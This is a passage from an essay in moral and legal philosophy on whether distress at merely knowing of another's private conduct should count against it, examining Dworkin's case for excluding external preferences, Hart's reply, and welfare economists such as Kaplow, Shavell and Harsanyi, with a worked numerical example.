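Ten has two good replies. The first is that most of the people who suffer this distress aren't utilitarians. They may think the rite is wrong because God forbids it, not because of its consequences. Their distress exists before any utilitarian judges the rite, so a utilitarian has to count it like any other pain. It would be irrational for a utilitarian herself to be distressed by an act that she knew did no other damage. The second reply is that prohibiting the rite is a separate act with its own consequences, including relief for a thousand people. Even if their distress can't make the rite wrong, a utilitarian can hold that the woman does nothing wrong and that the law should stop her anyway.

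Wollheim's view is also awkward because it excludes only the pain that comes from moral beliefs, so immediate revulsion still counts. As Ten points out, a man who is disgusted by the rite and can't say why would then have a claim that a neighbour with a carefully reasoned religious objection would lack.

Wollheim also argued that the conduct does not cause the pain at all. He read Mill as holding that a person who condemns an act without appealing to its consequences is only expressing a preference, and that such a preference concerns only his own life. On this reading, a man who thinks that other men's homosexuality distresses him has misunderstood his own feeling, which may come from his own desires and fears. Ten replies that people plainly have preferences about what others do. Mill said so himself, giving as one example a dislike of another person's tobacco smoke.

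Ten seems right that Wollheim can't derive his result from utilitarianism, but part of the idea holds without it. When a townsman says that the rite should stop because it is wrong, he is making a judgment that others can assess, and his distress can't show that it is correct. If the judgment is correct, the wrongness of the rite is his reason for objecting, and his sleepless nights add little to it. If it is mistaken, he suffers just as much, but the remedy is for him to give up the belief.

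### Adultery and the desecrated grave

Distress that depends on a moral belief sometimes seems to count. Suppose a wife discovers that her husband has had a lover for years. She never saw anything, and she would hardly mind if she thought fidelity unimportant. Or suppose a daughter hears that vandals have dug up her mother's grave, in a town she will never visit again. Their grief depends on beliefs as much as the townspeople's distress does, but most people would count it heavily against the husband and the vandals.

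The difference seems to be that the wife has a complaint that doesn't depend on her grief. Her husband promised to be faithful to her, and he would have wronged her by breaking that promise even if she had never found out, though finding out makes things worse for her. A stranger across town who hears about the affair might be almost as upset as she is. He judges, perhaps correctly, that adultery is wrong, but he has no complaint of his own against the husband. To have one, a distressed person must be wronged by the conduct, as well as being right that it is wrong.

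The grave is a harder case, because people disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. But by custom the daughter cares for the grave, and the vandals have interfered with that whether or not she finds out. The townspeople have no complaint apart from their distress, because no comparable relationship or promise connects them to the woman. They would have one if she had joined a community whose members all promised one another to give up such rites.

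A devout townsman could answer that God, or the town's old customs, does give him a claim on how his neighbours worship. Wright found this difficulty in Mill's comparison with the thief and the purse, and it remains. We need to know who has which claims before we can say whom the rite wrongs. Distress can't settle this, because minding a neighbour's worship, however strongly, doesn't give a person a claim over it.

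### Profound offense and the Skokie march

Feinberg reached a similar view in his account of profound offense, which people can feel without witnessing anything. Cohen-Almagor quotes him as saying that the offended person is outraged "on grounds quite independent of its effect on oneself". Those impersonal grounds make the outrage sound weightier than ordinary annoyance, but they also make it a poor basis for law, because the offended person thinks that the conduct is wrong, not that it has wronged her. If legislators ban unseen conduct to spare her feelings, they are in effect banning it for being immoral, which is the legal moralism Feinberg rejects. So the townspeople cannot use his balancing test against the private rite. A widow who learns that someone has mistreated her husband's body is in a different position, because she can think of herself as a victim.

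A plan for a Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, a suburb of Chicago, tested these distinctions. Most of Skokie's residents were Jewish, and some hundreds were Holocaust survivors. In March 1977 the National Socialist Party of America announced that it would assemble in front of the village hall. Its leader, Frank Collin, said that he had chosen Skokie to spite and offend the Jews. The village went to court to stop him. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the residents found the swastika abhorrent and that the survivors' memories tormented them, but it held that this did not justify an order against Collin's speech. He eventually held his rally in Chicago, so the distress in Skokie came from knowing about a march that never took place there.

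Feinberg and Cohen-Almagor agree that the residents could not have escaped their feelings by locking their doors and drawing the curtains. In that respect their distress resembled the townspeople's, but Collin was addressing the residents. If the same men had worn their armbands at a private dinner in another state, survivors who heard about it might have been sick with anger, but the dinner would not have been an attack on them in particular. An insult can wrong its target even if he is unmoved by it, like Wright's Marcus Aurelius. So the survivors, like the betrayed wife, had a complaint that was not based on their distress, though it may not have been strong enough to outweigh freedom of speech.

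Waldron thinks moral distress can be healthy, but he also defends laws against hate speech. According to Cohen-Almagor's summary of *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron argues that such speech attacks people's standing as equals and their entitlement to basic justice. The two positions are consistent if the harm is the loss of standing rather than the hurt feelings.

Cohen-Almagor would restrict more than Feinberg would. He thinks the law may limit expression that does severe and direct damage to people's sensibilities and undermines their dignity, sometimes even when they could avoid being exposed to it. He wants psychologists to help judges assess the severity of the offense. Yet he would give no weight to a racist's complaint that the sight of a mixed couple wounds him, even if psychologists found that he suffers a great deal, because complaints of that kind have morally deficient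 origins.

Performances of Wagner's music in Israel are harder to judge. Wagner was an antisemite, and the Nazis used his music at their ceremonies. In 2001 the conductor Daniel Barenboim planned to perform it at the Israel Festival. He agreed that nobody should have to hear it, and he thought that orchestras should keep it out of concerts for regular subscribers. But many survivors found it painful just to know that someone was playing Wagner in the country. The festival decided that it was too soon, and Barenboim agreed to conduct other composers instead. At the end of the concert, though, he asked the audience whether they wanted to hear Wagner, and conducted part of *Tristan und Isolde* as an encore.

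Unlike Collin, Barenboim meant no insult, and a ban would have denied the music to people who wanted to hear it. The survivors' complaint was therefore weaker than in Skokie, even if their pain was just as great. The festival may still have been right to change its programme, since people can give up a concert out of kindness even when they have no duty to do so.

A law that ranked such complaints by intensity would also give the most protection to whichever group reacted most fiercely, and every other group would then have a reason to react more fiercely next time. After the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in 2005, many Muslims took profound offense without having read the paper, and Cohen-Almagor reports that nearly 250 people died in the unrest. He concludes that speakers should think about how their words may harm bystanders. That is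 reasonable advice to an editor, but making it a rule for legislators would create the same incentive.

### Bork's comparison with smoke

Robert Bork, an American judge and legal scholar, thought that courts had no business ranking complaints in this way. In *Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems* (1971), he discussed *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on using contraceptives. He compared it to a case in which an electricity company and one of its customers challenge a limit on smoke. In each case, he argued, a majority restricts something that some people enjoy because others find it objectionable, and a judge has no principled way to decide whose gratification deserves more respect. In *The Tempting of America* (1990) he added that knowing about an activity is itself a harm to people who find it profoundly immoral. (Some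 economists count moral costs in a similar spirit.)

Bork's main claim was that judges should leave such choices to legislatures unless the Constitution settles them. A legislator could agree and still vote to allow contraceptives. The comparison with smoke is weak as a claim about harm, because smoke damages the lungs even of people who don't notice it or who like the smell, while other people's contraception does nothing to a person who doesn't know about it. Bork is right that the distress is real, and that a legislator who ignores it isn't being neutral between the couple and their critics. But the stranger's distress about the affair is also real, and nobody thinks his claim is equal to the wife's.

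### Whether the distress is a fixed cost

The comparison with smoke may also mislead by implying that each household that practises the rite causes a fixed amount of distress. Tolerating the rite causes less distress than it first appears to if people get used to what they hate, and more if toleration makes them angrier.

Same-sex marriage in the United States provides some evidence, because many states legalized it at different times before the Supreme Court did so nationally in 2015. *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Associated with Reduced Implicit and Explicit Antigay Bias* (Ofosu et al., 2019) analysed about a million responses from a twelve-year period. The responses covered explicit bias, which people report themselves, and implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people make certain associations. Both were already falling before legalization and fell faster afterwards.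 But in states that had never legalized same-sex marriage themselves, antigay bias rose after the national ruling.

So a change in the law may reduce hostility in places that choose it and increase hostility in places that don't. The study can't establish that the law was responsible, since states may have legalized same-sex marriage when local opinion was about to shift anyway. Still, the rise in bias suggests that people don't always get used to a practice once the law allows it.

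Some moral objections hardly weaken as the benefits of allowing a practice grow. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 Americans about whether the law should allow payments to kidney donors, and varied how many extra transplants the payments would bring. Many respondents favoured payments and many opposed them whatever the number of transplants, but about 20 percent would switch to supporting payments if the gain was large enough. Respondents especially disliked systems in which patients pay donors directly, which they considered unfair.

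For about a fifth of these people, then, saving enough lives could outweigh a moral objection. But it isn't clear that the firm opponents were protecting themselves from distress. Someone who thinks that payments exploit poor donors is worried about the donors, and wouldn't withdraw her objection just to relieve her own distress.

People may often be concerned for a victim even when outsiders see none. *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) reports five studies in which people tended to perceive victims and suffering in acts that seemed wrong to them but apparently hurt nobody. The reaction appeared to be automatic, not an excuse worked out afterwards. If the townspeople think like this, many of them won't accept that they are merely distressed at knowing about the rite. They will say that it is hurting the woman's children, or the town. Those are claims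 about ordinary harm, so others may ask for evidence, and perceiving a victim is not evidence that there is one.

None of these studies measured how much the respondents suffered. A man can go on disapproving of his neighbours' marriage but stop losing sleep over it within a month, and another can learn to give tolerant answers while minding as much as ever. Average hostility can also fall while a small group becomes more miserable. To find out whether bare-knowledge distress fades, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they learned of a practice, and ask them how often they thought about it and how bad they felt. Even if the townspeople could get used to the rite, that wouldn't settle who should adjust, because the woman might also get used to living without it in time.

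## Dworkin's argument for excluding external preferences

One way to decide who should adjust is to add up what everyone wants. The townspeople far outnumber the woman, so the total may well go against her. Dworkin argues that a government may add up preferences this way only if it first leaves out the external ones. In his view, a government that counted the townspeople's wish, however sincere and strong, would fail to treat the woman as their equal.

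Dworkin made the argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and reworked it a few years later in an essay on pornography. He kept much the same conclusion but changed the premises, so some objections that damage the earlier version don't apply to the later one.

### The argument of *Taking Rights Seriously*

The argument grew out of a puzzle about two law schools, which Dworkin discussed in The New York Review of Books. In 1945 the University of Texas rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law admitted only whites. In 1970 the University of Washington rejected a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, whose scores and grades would have been good enough if he had been black, Filipino, Chicano or American Indian. Dworkin thought Texas had violated Sweatt's right to be treated as an equal, and that Washington might not have violated DeFunis's. But each school could claim that its policy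 made the community as a whole better off, and Texas's claim might have been true, because many white citizens of the state wanted segregation.

Dworkin starts from what attracts people to that kind of claim, which is that utilitarianism gives each person's wishes the same weight. Mill repeated Bentham's maxim, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". If a town builds a road because drivers gain more than residents lose, the residents can't complain of being ignored, since their losses counted in full.

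Dworkin argues that external preferences spoil this equality. He imagines a scarce medicine and many healthy, racist citizens who want it to go to a white patient, although a black patient needs it more. If the government counts their wish, the black patient may lose the medicine because of the preferences of people who have no use for it themselves. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) quotes Dworkin's complaint that, when other people's external preferences count, a person's chances depend on "the respect or affection they have for him or for his way of life".

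An external preference can be favourable as well as hostile. Dworkin also imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some citizens who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their wish counts, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from that of somebody who enjoys his success, which Dworkin calls "a form of double counting". Other non-swimmers favour the pool because they think the theatre immoral. If the town counts their wish, actors and audiences lose out because their neighbours look down on what they enjoy.

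Dworkin concludes that "the only defensible form of utilitarianism" would count personal preferences and ignore external ones, though he later added that he wasn't recommending even this form. But no election separates the two kinds of preference, because a ballot doesn't show the voter's reasons. A white voter may support segregation because he wants less competition for his son's place at law school, because he despises black people, or for both reasons.

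Dworkin's solution is to give everyone a right to a liberty when external preferences seem likely, in advance, to tip a decision against it. The right overrides the majority's decision. He includes free speech and the choice of sexual partners among these liberties, but not the freedom to drive both ways on Lexington Avenue or the freedom to work more than ten hours a day, which the Supreme Court had protected in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). To defend this list, he only has to show that prejudice is more likely to decide laws about sex than laws about contracts, not that sex matters more to a good life than contracts do.

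### Double weight in algebra

"Double counting" is a loose phrase, since nobody in the pool example votes twice. Some algebra makes clear what gets the extra weight. Let $p_i$ be person $i$'s personal welfare, which includes things like health, income and undisturbed sleep. Let $a_{ij}$ be $i$'s concern for $j$'s welfare, which is positive for affection and negative for ill will. Let $m_{ij}$ be $i$'s stake in how $j$ behaves, whether or not the behaviour is good for $j$. Then person $i$'s utility is

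$$u_i = p_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,p_j + \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}$$

A utilitarian adds up everyone's utility. Each person's welfare $p_j$ appears once in $j$'s own utility, and again in the utility of everybody who cares about $j$. Collecting these terms gives

$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_j \Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}\Bigr) p_j + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}$$

So $j$'s welfare has a weight of 1 plus the sum of other people's concern for $j$. Suppose the medicine would do the white patient 6 units of good and the black patient 10. If a hundred healthy citizens each care about the white patient at a rate of 0.01 and are indifferent to the black patient, the white patient's weight is 2. Giving him the medicine then adds 12 to the total, while giving it to the black patient adds only 10, even though the black patient needs it more and nobody hates him. If the same citizens disliked the black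 patient, each with a concern of −0.01 for him, his weight would be zero. If they disliked him any more than that, his weight would be negative, and a utilitarian would have to treat his suffering as a gain.

Chang reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore people's concern for one another in social evaluation, to avoid "double or rather multiple counting". The algebra supports his view, with the qualification that multiple counting threatens equality only when some people receive more concern than others. If everyone had a family whose concern totalled 0.5, every weight would rise to 1.5 and, leaving the $m$ terms aside, policies would rank exactly as before. But unequal concern gives a man with six loving daughters an advantage over a hermit.

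The double-counting argument doesn't apply to the $m$ terms, because $p_j$ doesn't appear in them. On the earlier figures, the woman loses because the rite adds 10 units to her welfare and takes 20 from the townspeople's, but her welfare still has a weight of 1. A government that set every $a_{ij}$ to zero would remove her friend's support and the ill-wishers' malice from the sum, but not the townspeople's 20 units. Excluding those requires an argument other than double weight. Dworkin's words about respect for a person's "way of life" do cover the townspeople, but there he assumes that such respect shouldn't affect her share and doesn't derive this from double counting.

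### Hart's reply

Hart thought Dworkin's argument failed, though he might have welcomed its conclusion, since he had already rejected any right to protection from bare-knowledge distress. His reply, *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), appears in Nino's collection *Rights*. He points out that in the pool example the swimmer's preference and his neighbour's each count once. Real double counting would be giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. Ignoring the neighbour's disinterested wish would be "undercounting", which Hart presumes is just as bad. Baker had made a similar objection the year before, calling the exclusion "half counting". Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

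Hart and Dworkin have different kinds of equality in mind. Every $u_i$ has a weight of 1 in the sum, so everyone has an equal voice, as Hart says. But the $p_j$ have unequal weights, so people's welfare doesn't count equally, as Dworkin says. A government that counts people's concern for one another can't achieve both kinds of equality unless everyone receives the same amount of concern from others.

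Which kind matters more seems to depend on the decision. If the town holds a vote on the pool and officials throw away the non-swimmers' ballots, those citizens have no say, and Hart's complaint is strong. Doctors who allocate medicine by need, however, take nothing from the white patient's admirers by ignoring their affection, because the admirers' own health still counts in full.

Hart argues that hostile preferences don't even appear to involve double counting, since nobody is adding support to anyone else's wish. Dworkin has to say instead that denying people a liberty because others dislike how they live treats them as inferior. But then he is objecting to the content of the preference, and it no longer matters that the preference is external. Hart also doubts that such a denial has to express contempt, since a majority may think a minority's conduct sinful and still regard its members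 as equals. The message to the losers may be only "You and your supporters are too few", and in a working democracy they can try again.

Hart is right that external preferences need not express contempt. A missionary who wants to ban the rite to save the woman's soul presumably thinks her soul is worth as much as his own. But the objection to counting external preferences can't rest only on their content. The citizens who are merely fond of the white patient wish no one harm, yet the sicker man loses because fewer people are fond of him, which is a poor reason for him to lose.

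Hart objects more broadly that equality is the wrong basis for these liberties. A tyrant who banned every form of worship would treat all believers alike, yet do more evil than if he had banned only one. Dworkin's account also implies that people have fewer rights in a more tolerant society, because a liberty becomes a right only where prejudice threatens it. And the argument gives no grounds for objecting to a tyrant who never claims to serve the general welfare. Hart allows that Dworkin could reply that he meant the argument for present-day Western democracies. Dworkin had called the argument only one possible ground for rights.

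That reply doesn't address threats to liberty from personal preferences. People may want to suppress a newspaper because it is bad for business, and their wish would still count if every external preference were excluded. Hart thinks we can't avoid saying that some liberties are too precious to depend on a count of preferences, however fair the count.

### The Nazi and Sarah's admirers

Dworkin's essay on pornography first appeared in 1981, in response to an official British report of 1979. He observes that the harm principle doesn't by itself support tolerance of pornography unless the principle is stated in a form too strong to accept. His revised argument about external preferences, later in the essay, is more about neutrality than double weight.

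Dworkin argues that a utilitarian official who weighs every preference on the same scale can be neutral between poetry and football, but not about the preferences of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled, and Jews fewer, "just because of who they are". The official's own theory is that people's preferences deserve equal weight, and the Nazi's theory is that they don't. Both theories answer the same question, so the official can't accept one without rejecting the other. Utilitarianism itself therefore gives him a reason to oppose what the Nazi wants, but no such reason to oppose what the football fan wants.

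Dworkin uses another example to show that the argument doesn't depend on hatred. Suppose many people admire a woman called Sarah so much that they want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. Their wish is kind, but if the official satisfies it, he gives Sarah's preferences the double weight that his own theory rules out.

Chang doubts that this is a contradiction. A utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it in public, and still count the satisfaction its followers would get from seeing it carried out. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take roughly this position on fairness. They reject it as a guide to policy but count people's taste for fairness like any other taste.

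*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if a Nazi's preference won the count, his victory would be strange, because he would get his policy for the utilitarian reason that enough people wanted it strongly enough, not because Jews matter less. The article still finds it morally inconsistent to value Sarah's preference twice, whatever the effect on the final sum.

Chang seems right that a utilitarian can count political preferences without logical contradiction. An election officer who counts votes for a party he loathes doesn't agree with it by counting them. But the utilitarian, unlike the officer, has undertaken to do what is best. As Chang says, a utilitarian who counts political preferences will sometimes have to make people's own lives worse to please believers in a theory he thinks false. He must also find out what others believe before he knows what is right. This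 is a reason to exclude such preferences, though a weaker one than Dworkin claimed to have.

The argument from neutrality also excludes too many preferences. A citizen who wants society to follow Rawls's principles of justice bases her preference on a rival to utilitarianism, so the official would have to ignore it along with the Nazi's, even though Rawls's theory is egalitarian.

In other cases the argument excludes too little. A mother who wants the medicine for her son doesn't hold a theory that sons count double. If a hundred people love Sarah and each adds 0.01 to the weight of 1 that her welfare already has, its total weight is 2, whether or not any of them thinks she deserves it. Similarly, many of the townspeople find the rite disgusting, or think it wrong, but have no view about whose preferences should count. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who notes that a person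 can think certain roles immoral for women without believing that women are worth less than men.

Chang therefore gives a broader reason for the exclusion. Utilitarianism appeals to people who want to give everyone's interests equal weight, and someone committed to that ideal would refuse to let partiality decide the outcome, even partiality that isn't based on a theory. This argument excludes the preferences of the mother and of the people who simply love Sarah. (The economist John Harsanyi at first used a similar idea to exclude only antisocial preferences such as malice and envy.) But Chang's argument doesn't obviously exclude the preference of a townsman whose disgust is impartial and who would object to the rite whoever performed it.

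Both versions may also create more rights than Dworkin wanted. If a decision wrongs people whenever external preferences change the outcome, theatre-goers who lose to the swimmers and their admirers have a right that the pool not be built. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* raises the worry that so many rights would trivialize the idea of a right.

### Personal preferences that rest on external ones

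A white student's preference for white classmates looks personal, because it concerns the company he will keep. Dworkin excludes it as "parasitic" on an external preference, because the student wouldn't have it without his prejudice. But if a student wants the school to reject black applicants only because he would then face less competition, his preference is personal and counts. Counting greed but not prejudice seems odd, but Dworkin can reply that the greedy student is only competing for a place, and would be just as happy if the school rejected everyone with red hair. The utilitarian sum includes his preference along with the equally strong, opposing preferences of the applicants he hopes to displace.

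External preferences are harder to exclude when one person's loss comes from another person's prejudice. Suppose house prices fall in the woman's street because buyers dislike the rite. Her neighbour may not care how she worships, but he loses money when he sells, and his interest in that money is personal. If the town bans the rite to protect his savings, it gives the buyers what they want without counting their preference.

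The United States Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). A Florida court had taken a child from her white mother, who had married a black man, partly because it expected the child to suffer from other people's prejudice. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the law may be unable to reach private biases but cannot "directly or indirectly, give them effect". If the Court had asked only whether the child's suffering would be real and personal, it might have decided the other way.

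But excluding every preference that depends on an external one would exclude too much. Dworkin is willing to disregard an ascetic's wish to have less so that others can have more, since the wish rests on a moral theory about what others should have. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would regard the ascetic's frugality as a distortion and have a reason to make him consume more. The same planner would want environmentalists to recycle less, because their satisfaction in recycling comes from their moral convictions. Kaplow and Shavell say Dworkin's rule also implies that an opera singer shouldn't perform if she wouldn't do it for the fee alone but does it because she enjoys pleasing an audience.

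Chang suggests a better boundary. A government should count people's moral convictions where they shape what those people want for their own lives, and ignore them where they concern how others live. The ascetic may then eat as little as he likes, and nobody has to correct the singer. Dworkin comes close to this view when he discusses public displays of pornography. He would let people's wishes support a restriction if they concern "the character of the sexual experience people want for themselves" and not how others should live.

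Chang's boundary is still unclear for the white student, whose wish concerns both his own life and other people's. He can choose his friends without anyone's permission, but he can have an all-white class only if the school turns away students who aren't white. To settle such cases, we would have to ask what satisfying a preference requires of other people, as well as where the preference came from.

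### Distress that comes from an external preference

The townspeople could do something similar. If a townsman's wish that the woman stop doesn't count, he can leave it out and claim only for his lost sleep. In the formula, this moves his loss from $m$ to $p$. If Dworkin allows this, the exclusion achieves very little, since people who care strongly about how others live usually feel bad when they don't get their way.

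Chang thinks the trouble arises because Dworkin doesn't say what counts as a good. If goods include the satisfaction of external preferences, every external preference is also a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin may mean only the person's own sensory or physical experiences. That definition excludes the mere satisfaction of getting one's way, but it doesn't exclude the townsman's claim, because a sleepless night is a physical experience.

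Dworkin could apply the test he uses on the white student and exclude any distress that a person wouldn't feel without the external preference. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar proposal, under which a utilitarian would ignore pains that people suffer only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

Either test brings back the difficulty that Ten found in Wollheim, because unreasoned disgust, like that of the man with the snakes upstairs, would still count.

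Perhaps this matters less if we separate two uses of distress. A town can treat the townsman's insomnia as a reason to pay for his doctor, as it would if he were losing sleep over a ghost. Restricting the woman because of his insomnia would be a further step. Dworkin's argument only has to rule out that step, and it can also do so for the man with the snakes.

### Generous preferences

Hart's best example against excluding external preferences is Parliament's legalization of private sex between men in England in 1967. The deciding support may well have come from the generosity of heterosexuals who had nothing to gain. Parliament heard external preferences on both sides, and Hart asks how the defeated opponents could complain of unfair treatment.

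They couldn't, as far as the procedure goes, but Dworkin's rule would have reached the same result more securely. If external preferences on both sides had been excluded, there would have been few or no personal preferences against gay men's wish to live as they chose, and they wouldn't have needed allies. The woman's friend is in the same position as the heterosexual reformers. If the town ignores his wish that she be free to continue, she loses a supporter but also nearly all her opponents. He can still help her with his own time and money.

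Excluding generous preferences does more damage when the beneficiaries can't speak for themselves. Small children have no vote, so if officials could identify and discard the votes that parents cast for a playground on their children's behalf, nobody would represent the children. A planner who knew how much the children would enjoy the playground could instead count their enjoyment directly. Dworkin's exclusion is therefore more plausible as advice to such a planner than as a rule about which votes to count.

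Keeping the generous preferences and dropping only the unkind ones can still give some people's welfare more weight than others'. Chang describes a white man who is glad when black people succeed and gladder when white people do. He bears nobody ill will, but if most citizens resemble him, white people's welfare will have the greater weight, and the patient with fewer admirers will lose the medicine again.

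Dworkin defended preferential admissions partly by appealing to the ideal that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. *Taking Dworkin Seriously* (1985) objects that he elsewhere accepts justifications based on ideals only when they are uncontroversial, and that nobody has ever called preferential treatment uncontroversial. Dworkin could correctly answer that a government acting on an ideal isn't counting anyone's preference for it, but he would then have to explain why the university may act on a contested ideal of equality when the townspeople may not act on their ideal about worship.

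### Autonomy as the ground of respect

A rival view holds that Dworkin was wrong to sort preferences by their object. On this view, a preference earns respect by being autonomous, meaning that the person formed it by her own reflection and would stand by it. Suppose a woman spends years thinking about slaughterhouses and concludes that nobody should eat meat. She also craves a brand of crisps because of an advertisement. Dworkin would count the craving and ignore the conviction, although the conviction is much more autonomous.

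Dworkin's account has trouble with a wife who grew up believing that she deserves very little, and so asks for very little. Her preference is purely personal, so his rule against counting external preferences gives him no reason to question it. Someone who cares about autonomy would at least ask how she came to have it.

But the rival view gives no protection against a thoughtful bigot. A man may read widely, reflect for years and remain a Nazi, and if autonomy is enough, his preference counts in full. To avoid this, a defender of the view has to say why autonomy deserves respect. The usual answer is that people should be in charge of their own lives. Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy", which Chang adopts with some qualifications, fits that answer because it makes a person's wants the test of what is good for that person, not of what is good for her neighbours. So the opponent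 of meat decides what she eats and may try to persuade everyone else, but her conviction gives her no authority over what they eat.

The argument then depends on the object of the preference again, though for a different reason. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, Feinberg reaches much the same position, excluding moralistic preferences because laws based on them strip people of their autonomy. This reasoning excludes the townspeople's 20 units from the sum, even if every one of them regards the woman as an equal, because the rite is hers to decide about.

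## Counting every preference, excluding hostile ones, or excluding all external ones

People who add up welfare disagree about whether to count the townspeople's objections. Some economists count every preference, some exclude only hostile ones, and some exclude all external ones.

The household example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose the woman gains 50 units of welfare from the rite. Ten neighbours lose 3 units each because the chanting comes through the wall. Another 150 people lose 1 unit each because they sincerely think the rite is wrong, and 50 people who wish her ill lose 1 unit each because she is enjoying herself. Her friend, who is glad for her, gains 5 units. If she gives up the rite, no one gains or loses anything.

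| | Everything counted | Hostile preferences excluded | All external preferences excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten neighbours, from noise | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 150 moral objectors | −150 | −150 | 0 |
| 50 ill-wishers | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Her friend | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | −175 | −125 | 20 |
| What the rite must be worth to her for a positive total | More than 225 | More than 175 | More than 30 |

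Excluding the spite improves the total by 50 units, but she still loses. The exclusion would change the verdict only if the rite were worth between 175 and 225 to her. The sincere objectors, who may not wish her any harm, count against her three times as much as the ill-wishers do, although people who worry about cruel majorities tend to picture spite.

With spite excluded, she would win if there were fewer than 25 objectors, or if the 150 minded less than a sixth as much. She could still lose if every external preference were excluded. If 17 neighbours could hear the chanting, they would lose 51 units in total, and the town would have a reason to quieten her. All these figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's disgust with another's devotion.

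### Why some economists count everything

The case for counting every preference starts from a broad idea of welfare. Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, include people's feelings for others, their aesthetic fulfilment and anything else they value. They argue that judging policies by welfare is morally compelling because welfare consists of what matters to people, and that analysts should not decide what ought to matter to them. If a man feels better knowing that a vicious criminal is getting the punishment he deserves, they count that feeling as they would his pleasure in a fine wine, according to how strongly he feels it. They don't accept desert itself as a reason to punish. On this view, the objectors' distress at the rite counts for 150 units, whether or not their objection is correct.

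Kaplow and Shavell's *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000) leaves open how a society should weigh one person's welfare against another's, so it doesn't insist on simple addition. It remarks that a society could formally give someone's welfare less weight because her preferences are objectionable. That would differ from ignoring spite, because it would reduce a spiteful person's claim to food and medicine as well as his claim to see someone else suffer.

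Kaplow and Shavell's other main argument relies on the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone is better off under one policy than under another, the first policy is better. They argue that anyone who gives independent weight to something besides welfare will sometimes have to violate this principle. The conflict is easiest to see when everyone is in the same position. Suppose a town has 151 households, each with its own rite. Each household gains 50 units from practising its rite and loses 1 unit for every other household's rite. If they all practise, each gains 50 units and loses 150, so all of them would prefer a general ban. A planner who ignores external preferences counts only the gains and favours letting the rites continue.

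That example is persuasive because each household gives up something to get what it wants from the others. In the original case, the woman bears nearly the whole burden of a ban, and the objectors give up nothing. Kaplow and Shavell think the symmetrical case matters anyway, because under familiar tests of impartiality, such as the Golden Rule, people judge a rule as if they might be in anyone's position. But a person who didn't know which of the 212 people in the example she would be, and who cared only about her average prospects, would vote for the ban. Chang and his opponents disagree partly about whether that is the right test of a moral rule.

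Sadism is the obvious difficulty for the view that every preference counts. According to Chang, Kaplow and Shavell suggest that a sadist's gain will be smaller than other people's losses, and that policies which frustrate sadistic preferences may weaken them over time. The British philosopher R. M. Hare had defended utilitarianism in a similar way, arguing that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that many weak preferences can add up to as much as a strong one. None of the ill-wishers loses more than 1 unit over a rite worth 50 to the woman, but there are fifty of them. He also does not think that the wrong of persecuting a minority can depend on whether the majority's hatred would eventually fade.

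### Moral objections as costs

The American judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi (2014) discusses the place of people's values in economics in *Of Tastes and Values*, a lecture that became part of his book on the future of law and economics. He treats the distress people feel when others offend against those values as a real cost. Porat (2016) names this kind of cost after him in *The Future of Law and Economics and the Calabresian External Moral Costs*.

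Calabresi also considers how institutions can keep moral costs down. Many people would be appalled to hear that a construction manager had approved a project knowing that workers might die. As the Cato Institute's review of his book explains, they would also be appalled to hear government safety officials reason the same way. Tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause, also puts a price on lives to some extent, but Calabresi thinks its moral costs are lower.

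On this approach the objectors' 150 units are as real as the neighbours' lost sleep, but a ban is only one way to reduce them. If the objectors' distress comes from the town's apparent approval, the council could leave the rite out of its festival programme, which might relieve them without taking anything from the woman. If nothing like that works, their loss still counts in the sum, whereas Mill would never have included it.

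Cserne observes that economists fit repugnance into their models as a kind of preference or spillover, and tend to set aside reasons of justice and rights. An objector who says that the rite is an insult to God isn't reporting a loss in his own welfare, and he may want it stopped even if he expects to lose customers as a result. *Should we all be welfare economists?* raises the same difficulty for Kaplow and Shavell, noting that people may put a moral or aesthetic ideal ahead of their own well-being. A planner who counts only how the objector's own life goes misses most of what he cares about, but if she counts everything he values, his "welfare" includes things that may make his life no better.

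### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but he thought that some satisfactions should count for nothing, including those of sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued, in a passage Chang quotes, that our moral commitments to other people rest on "a general goodwill and human sympathy". My goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person's hunger or broken leg still counts, because he remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality".

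Some economists had reached similar conclusions about crime. George Stigler suggested in 1970 that when society regards the pleasure of a crime as illicit, the offender's gain is not a gain to society. In 1987 Shavell himself suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not count toward social welfare.

Harsanyi's argument depends on motive. The neighbours who can't sleep also want something that would make the woman worse off, but goodwill towards them may well oblige us to help them. The ill-wishers differ because her suffering is what they want. A sincere objector doesn't want her to suffer, and may even believe she would be happier without the rite, so the argument gives no reason to ignore him.

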